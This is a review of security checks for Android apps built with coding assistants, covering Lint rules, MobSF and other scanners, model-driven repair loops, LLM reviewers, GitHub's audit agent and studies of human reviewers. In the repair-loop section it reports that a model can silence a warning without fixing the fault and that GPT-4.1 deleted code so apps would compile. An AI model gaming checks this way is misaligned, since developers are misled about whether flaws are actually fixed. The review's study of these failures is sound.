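A team that builds an Android app with a coding assistant can check the code in the editor, scan the finished app, and ask models and people to review it. All of these checks miss faults. When researchers tested 60 deliberately vulnerable apps, the scanner MobSF found 11 of the 60 known flaws and a language model found 43. But models also raise false alarms, and GitHub still has a person check everything its AI agent reports. None of the Android tests below deliberately used code written by an assistant, so they are only a rough guide to how well the same checks would work on generated apps.

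### Android Lint in the editor

Android Lint, Android Studio's built-in analyser, is usually the first check. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lint has hundreds of built-in rules and runs by default on nearly every Android project. Some rules read Java or Kotlin source, and others read the manifest, layouts or build files. Together they at least partly cover most of the patterns described earlier.

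| Pattern | What Lint can flag |
|---|---|
| Trust-all code | Empty trust managers, and hostname verifiers that always return true |
| Weak encryption settings | ECB mode, AES without a named mode, and fixed seeds for random numbers |
| Hard-coded secrets | Private key files packed into the app, but not most passwords in the code |
| Components open to other apps | Exported services, receivers and content providers that require no permission |
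| Unsafe WebView settings | JavaScript switched on |
| Unprotected storage | Files that every app can read |

By default, Lint treats a packaged private key as a fatal error but reports the rest as warnings, which don't stop the app from building. A coding agent that checks its work only by building the app may leave those problems unfixed unless someone tells it to run Lint and read the results.

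A Lint rule is a small program. A rule that catches an empty trust manager works like this:

1. It asks Lint for source code, so Lint passes it Java and Kotlin files and skips the manifest.
2. It names the interface `X509TrustManager`, and Lint calls the rule for every class that implements it.
3. It finds the methods `checkServerTrusted` and `checkClientTrusted` in that class and looks at whether they do anything.
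4. If one of them is empty, it reports a problem and marks the method in the editor.

Lint's own rule for this case, `TrustAllX509TrustManager`, covers only methods that do nothing. This one accepts every certificate too, but it isn't empty:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) {
    Log.d("Network", "Checking certificate");
}
```

Lint's broader rule against custom trust managers would flag this code, but it also flags trust managers that check certificates properly. Neither rule determines whether a connection uses the class, so a Lint warning indicates a smell but not necessarily a vulnerability.

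Fakorede and colleagues publish a similar rule for random numbers. It uses Lint to find every call to a method named `setSeed`, confirms that the method belongs to `SecureRandom`, and reports the call if the seed is a constant. This check needs only a few lines of the app's code.

Messages between apps are harder to judge because the right fix depends on what the developer wants. Briner (2021), in *Developer Tool Support for Security Code Smells*, built an Android Studio plug-in that detects six of the 12 communication smells in Gadient and colleagues' catalogue and offers a fix for each. For example, if an app gives another app temporary access to data, the plug-in counts the calls that grant and revoke access. If there are too few revoking calls, it offers to insert a method that revokes access. The developer still has to decide when the app should call that method.

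Briner tried the plug-in on 25 randomly chosen open-source apps and a few from the earlier study, and it found 92 smells. The thesis gives two figures for the share the plug-in could fix, more than 91% in the abstract and 77% in the introduction. Most of the critical cases in the earlier study came from implicit pending intents and unprotected broadcast receivers. The plug-in handles implicit pending intents but not unprotected broadcast receivers.

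### Lint rules written by a model

Teams can add their own rules to Lint, for instance to ban a networking library they no longer trust. Writing a rule takes detailed knowledge of Lint's programming interface, so Fakorede and colleagues tested whether language models could write rules from a plain description.

The researchers selected 113 rules that Google's developers had written, nine of them about security. Each model received only the rule's description and had to write the program. The researchers compiled it and ran the original tests for that rule, whose code the models never saw. In a second experiment, the models also received passages from Lint's documentation and could correct their programs up to four times after seeing compiler errors and failed tests.

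| Model | Passed on a single attempt | At least one of five attempts passed | Passed with documentation and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 48% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 13% | 38% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 14% | 32% | 57% |

At first, many programs failed to compile, often because the model had invented a function that Lint doesn't have. Giving the models compiler errors and documentation solved most of that problem, and Claude and Gemini then produced a version that compiled for 99% of the rules.

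The remaining failures are more worrying for security. Across all correction experiments, 441 rules compiled but never passed their tests, and 383 of them (87%) missed code they should have flagged. More than half of those 383 reported nothing. A developer who installs such a rule will see no warnings and may conclude that the project is clean. Documentation didn't help because it describes Lint's functions, not how to recognize a particular fault.

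The nine security rules did better than average, with about 80% passing, but nine is a small sample. The study also provides less evidence about false alarms than about missed faults, because the tests varied in how much harmless code they included. A team starting from a description wouldn't have Google's tests to correct the model's mistakes, so it would have to write its own, with examples of code the rule should flag and code it should ignore.

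A rule's description has to be precise. The researchers had set aside 35 rules, many because their descriptions left out behaviour that the tests required. When they later tried these rules with documentation and corrections, only 12% passed.

### MobSF and other mobile analysers

Lint checks a project's source code. Mobile analysers such as MobSF can also unpack the finished app and search its code, manifest and libraries for known insecure patterns. This matters for certificate checks because much of the faulty code in existing apps came from third-party libraries.

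Researchers have measured these tools on code with known flaws. *Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses Ghera, a public collection of small vulnerable apps. *Development of a Reference Application* (Kronig, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, uses 28 flaws planted in three new apps. *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Android Application Vulnerability Analysis* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2024) uses vulnerable Java samples written for the study. MobSFscan, in the last row, is a version of MobSF for source code.

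| Test | Tool | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhou, 60 apps | MobSF | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| | APKHunt | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Kronig, three apps | MobSF | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| | Semgrep, free version | 8 of 18 cryptographic flaws (44%) |
| Kouliaridis and colleagues, code samples | Bearer | 29 of 90 (32%) |
| | MobSFscan | 12 of 90 (13%) |

The rows come from different material, so readers can't use them to rank all the tools. But in every test, the tools missed more than half of the flaws.

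The two analysers also missed different flaws. Wang and Zhou ran a third, Trueseeing, and the three tools together found 27 of the 60 flaws. APKHunt found four cryptographic flaws that the other two missed. Running several analysers catches more flaws but produces more warnings to read. MobSF alone reported 5,654 findings, or about 94 per app. Findings that don't match any of the 60 flaws aren't necessarily false alarms, because the apps may contain flaws that nobody has labelled. According to Wang and Zhou, though, many of the warnings concerned libraries, coding style and other minor matters.

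Kronig's results show that MobSF's detection can be uneven. It found the hard-coded encryption key, the exposed content provider and the app left debuggable. It flagged one use of the broken hash function SHA-1 but missed many others in the same app, along with the outdated cipher DES. It also listed many public constants as possible secrets, including a coordinate from a standard elliptic curve. Although MobSF found some of the flaws, it rated two of the three deliberately insecure apps "low risk", with scores of 60 and 64 out of 100.

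Semgrep found DES and more of the SHA-1 cases, but Kronig ran only its free Java security rules, which flagged nothing outside cryptography. None of the 28 planted flaws involved certificates, so the thesis doesn't show how either tool handles code that trusts all certificates. Kouliaridis and colleagues included ten samples of insecure communication, a category that also covers unencrypted traffic. Bearer found six and MobSFscan found one.

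Generated code could be even harder for these tools to check. *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites research suggesting that assistants can write a known flaw in an unfamiliar form that pattern-matching tools miss. None of the Android or Java studies described so far measured how often this happens.

A report with no certificate warnings is therefore weak evidence that an app checks certificates. Intercepting the running app's traffic in a laboratory, as Yang and colleagues did, tests this more directly, at least for the connections the tester triggers. Google also scans apps for vulnerabilities (Jiang and Schneider, 2024, *Making security easy*), but when Oltrogge and colleagues tested Google Play's checks, most of the faulty certificate code passed.

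### Sending the findings back to the model

If an analyser finds a fault, the team can ask the model to fix it. *LLM Security Guard for Code* (Kavian, Pourhashem Kallehbasti and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMSecGuard, an open-source system that does this automatically.

1. It sends the developer's request to a language model.
2. It runs one or more static analysers on the code that comes back, and collects their warnings and line numbers.
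3. If there are warnings, it turns them into a new prompt and asks the model for another version.
4. It stops when the analysers find nothing or when it reaches a set number of rounds. The developer then gets the code with any remaining warnings.

The team connected it to Llama 2 and two analysers, one of which, Semgrep, supports Java. They published the design without measuring whether it makes code safer, and planned an experiment comparing developers who use it with developers who use ordinary assistants.

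Researchers illustrated the need to check generated code with an example from ChatGPT 3.5. They gave the model a Stack Overflow question whose code used ECB mode, a constant key, a fixed salt and a hard-coded password, and asked for a secure version. The answer had the same four faults. After a much more detailed request, the model removed ECB mode and the constant key but kept the fixed salt and hard-coded password. It corrected those only after the researchers pointed to the lines. An analyser might find such lines for a novice who wouldn't know which ones to point to.

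The weakness is that repair stops when the analysers give no warnings. The tests above suggest that they would miss many Android flaws, so the model would not be prompted to repair those.

A model can also remove a warning without fixing the fault. For example, adding a log message to an empty trust manager would satisfy Lint's narrower rule. The model can instead delete the feature that triggered the warning, much as GPT-4.1 deleted code to make its AppForge apps compile.

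Fu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, gave Copilot Chat the warnings that static analysers had raised about generated Python and JavaScript code. It fixed up to 55.5% of the security issues. The warnings are therefore useful to a model, but even the best result left nearly half of the issues unfixed.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed repeatedly asked a model to improve programs, using four styles of prompt, and examined 400 versions. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The model was rewriting code rather than repairing specific warnings, so the figure doesn't apply directly to LLMSecGuard, but the study does show that a new version can contain faults that the old one lacked. A team that uses such a loop should rerun every security check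 and functional test after each change, not just the check that raised the warning.

More rounds may not help much either. In the Lint experiments, the models used test results to fix 260 of 596 rules that compiled but didn't work (44%). The researchers gave Gemini five more tries at each of its 16 remaining failures, and it solved none. Those were programming tasks, but a security loop could plausibly stop producing fixes in the same way.

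### Models as reviewers

In 2024, Kouliaridis and colleagues tested nine models as reviewers of Android code. They wrote 100 vulnerable samples, ten for each of OWASP's top ten mobile risks, and three more that handled private data without asking the user. They asked every model whether the code had any security issues and, if so, what they were.

| Model | Vulnerable samples identified (of 100) | Valid improvements suggested (of 90) |
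|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 81 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 83 |
| Nous Hermes Mixtral | 62 | 56 |
| Zephyr Beta | 54 | 56 |
| Zephyr Alpha | 53 | 58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 37 |
| MistralOrca | 37 | 38 |
| Llama 2 | 30 | 31 |

The second column is out of 90 because the researchers didn't score suggestions for the ten samples that were vulnerable libraries. They left out the same ten when they ran Bearer and MobSFscan.

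Code Llama detected vulnerabilities in the most samples but suggested a valid improvement for only about half of them. GPT-4 was much better at suggesting what to change. Nearly all the models beat the two conventional scanners, but half of the samples contained comments about the vulnerability, which made the test easier. Every sample was also vulnerable, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored well. The results don't show how often these models would raise a false alarm about safe code.

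All nine models are now old, but Wang and Zhou tested somewhat newer ones in 2025. On the 60 Ghera apps, OpenAI's o3 found 43 of the known flaws (72%) and reported 116 findings, about two per app. Together, three models found every flaw that the conventional analysers had found, plus 20 more. Every tool and model missed another 13.

In the same study, Wang and Zhou's system, which combines the reports of several models, flagged 136 vulnerabilities in 169 real Android apps. The researchers judged 104 genuine and 32 false, so nearly one report in four was a false alarm. A second stage, in which AI agents tested the reports on an emulated phone, correctly rejected 29 of the 32 false reports but confirmed only 57 of the 104 genuine ones. A team that trusted only confirmed reports would have missed the other 47 vulnerabilities.

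In September 2026, GitHub announced results from its own open-source agent. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) presents the findings and the taskflows, or sets of instructions, that guided the agent. Stubbings added steps that direct the model to the parts of an app that other apps can reach and to the faults that intents can cause, according to *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026). General security prompts tend to miss these.

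Two of the 24 vulnerabilities resemble patterns from the smell catalogues. The navigation app OsmAnd, with more than 10 million downloads, had an exported screen that accepted settings from any other app on the phone. A malicious app could have used it to learn where the user was travelling. The Wikipedia app checked only how a web address ended, so a lookalike domain could pass the check and open in the app's WebView. Because of a second faulty check, the page could also obtain the user's login cookies.

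A search for ECB mode or empty methods would find neither of these. To find them, a reviewer has to work out what the code is meant to allow and who can reach it. Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, interviewed Peter Stöckli, another GitHub researcher, about how the agent does this in audits of web software. Before looking for faults, the agent lists the program's components, entry points and user actions, and records what most of them are for. Running commands may be a library's whole purpose, but it is a vulnerability if it is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach it.

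Stöckli also says that long prompts can now make results worse, whereas older models needed more guidance. His team compares versions of each prompt and removes any instruction that has no measurable benefit.

GitHub's agent was better at finding faults than at judging how serious they were. It kept reporting minor issues after Stubbings told it not to, and sometimes described an attack as serious when another part of the app would have prevented it. GitHub hasn't published a false-alarm rate for the Android audits, and we don't know how many flaws the agent missed. Cost may also limit its use, since one audit of a medium-sized project can require many paid model requests.

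Sorting through a model's findings can take considerable work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The ratio isn't a false-alarm rate, because the raw findings would have included duplicates and trivial matters as well as mistakes. But a small Android team that uses a model to review code may have to do the same kind of sorting without GitHub's staff.

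Models can also do some of the sorting. GitHub has used its agent to pick out false alarms among static-analysis alerts for JavaScript projects and GitHub Actions, a tool for automating builds. Many of these alerts are wrong for reasons that a person sees at once but finds hard to express as a rule. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports that the agent's audits of web software left the researchers more time to check results by hand.

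### Finding a fault and avoiding it

A model that can find a fault in finished code may still introduce the same fault when asked to write a feature. ChatGPT 3.5 used a fixed salt in the encryption code it wrote for Kavian and colleagues. When they asked about the security risk of that line, it correctly explained why a salt should be random and different for each user.

One reason is that the two requests contain different information. "Encrypt this text" doesn't mention salts, and any program that encrypts the text seems to satisfy it. "What is the risk in this line?" identifies security as the concern and specifies where to look. A model reviewing code can also use the whole program as context, while a model writing code has to choose a key or a salt before it has written the rest.

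The same example suggests that the wording of a review request matters. When the researchers asked whether the code had any other security risks, ChatGPT suggested a better way to derive the key but overlooked the hard-coded password. It dealt with the password only when they asked about that line.

A model's high score at either finding faults or writing secure code doesn't show that it can do the other. A second request that asks only about security may therefore catch mistakes from the first, though self-review had mixed results in IOActive's tests.

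### The human reviewer

A developer usually decides whether to accept the code, whatever the tools report. Two well-known experiments tested whether people write less secure code with an assistant, and their results differed.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, including encrypting text, signing a message and querying a database. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 worked without one. People with the assistant wrote less secure code overall, and the difference was especially clear for encryption and database queries. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to produce safer code.

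In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, some with a Codex-based assistant and some without. The program stored items in a linked list, so the students had to manage memory correctly. The rate of critical security bugs was no more than 10% higher among students with the assistant than among those without it, and the researchers concluded that the assistant added little risk.

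The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A secure answer to Perry's encryption task depends on choosing the right cipher, mode and key, and the assistant could suggest an insecure choice that still worked. In Sandoval's task, the main danger was careless memory handling, which students also get wrong without an assistant. Android's encryption and certificate code is more like Perry's task. But both studies had few participants, many or all of them students, and used models that are now several years old. Neither involved an Android app or an agent that edits a whole project.

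More recent evidence on how people judge generated code is more limited. Glas and colleagues reviewed earlier research but ran no experiment. They conclude that experienced developers are generally more aware of the risks and better able to question a suggestion, while novices often lack the knowledge to do so and treat code as good enough if it works. Their example is a file-upload function by GPT-4o that ran correctly but let users overwrite other files and upload harmful programs.

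Experience only partly protects developers from missing security flaws in generated code. Glas and colleagues cite interviews in which developers were confident they could catch such flaws, but their performance didn't match their confidence. Glas and colleagues also warn that reviewers may struggle to keep up with the amount of code assistants produce, and that many organizations haven't decided who is responsible for checking it. They don't estimate how many flaws developers or reviewers would miss.

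GitHub's procedure is an example of a thorough human check. Stöckli says a researcher validates every report by hand, includes a demonstration of the problem, and stays available to answer questions and test the repair. He believes this contributes to the team's 95% fix rate. For the Android findings, the reviewer also had to know mobile apps well enough to notice when something else in the app made an apparent flaw harmless.

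A novice who builds an app with an agent can't easily do the same, and simply trying out the app won't reveal trust-all code.
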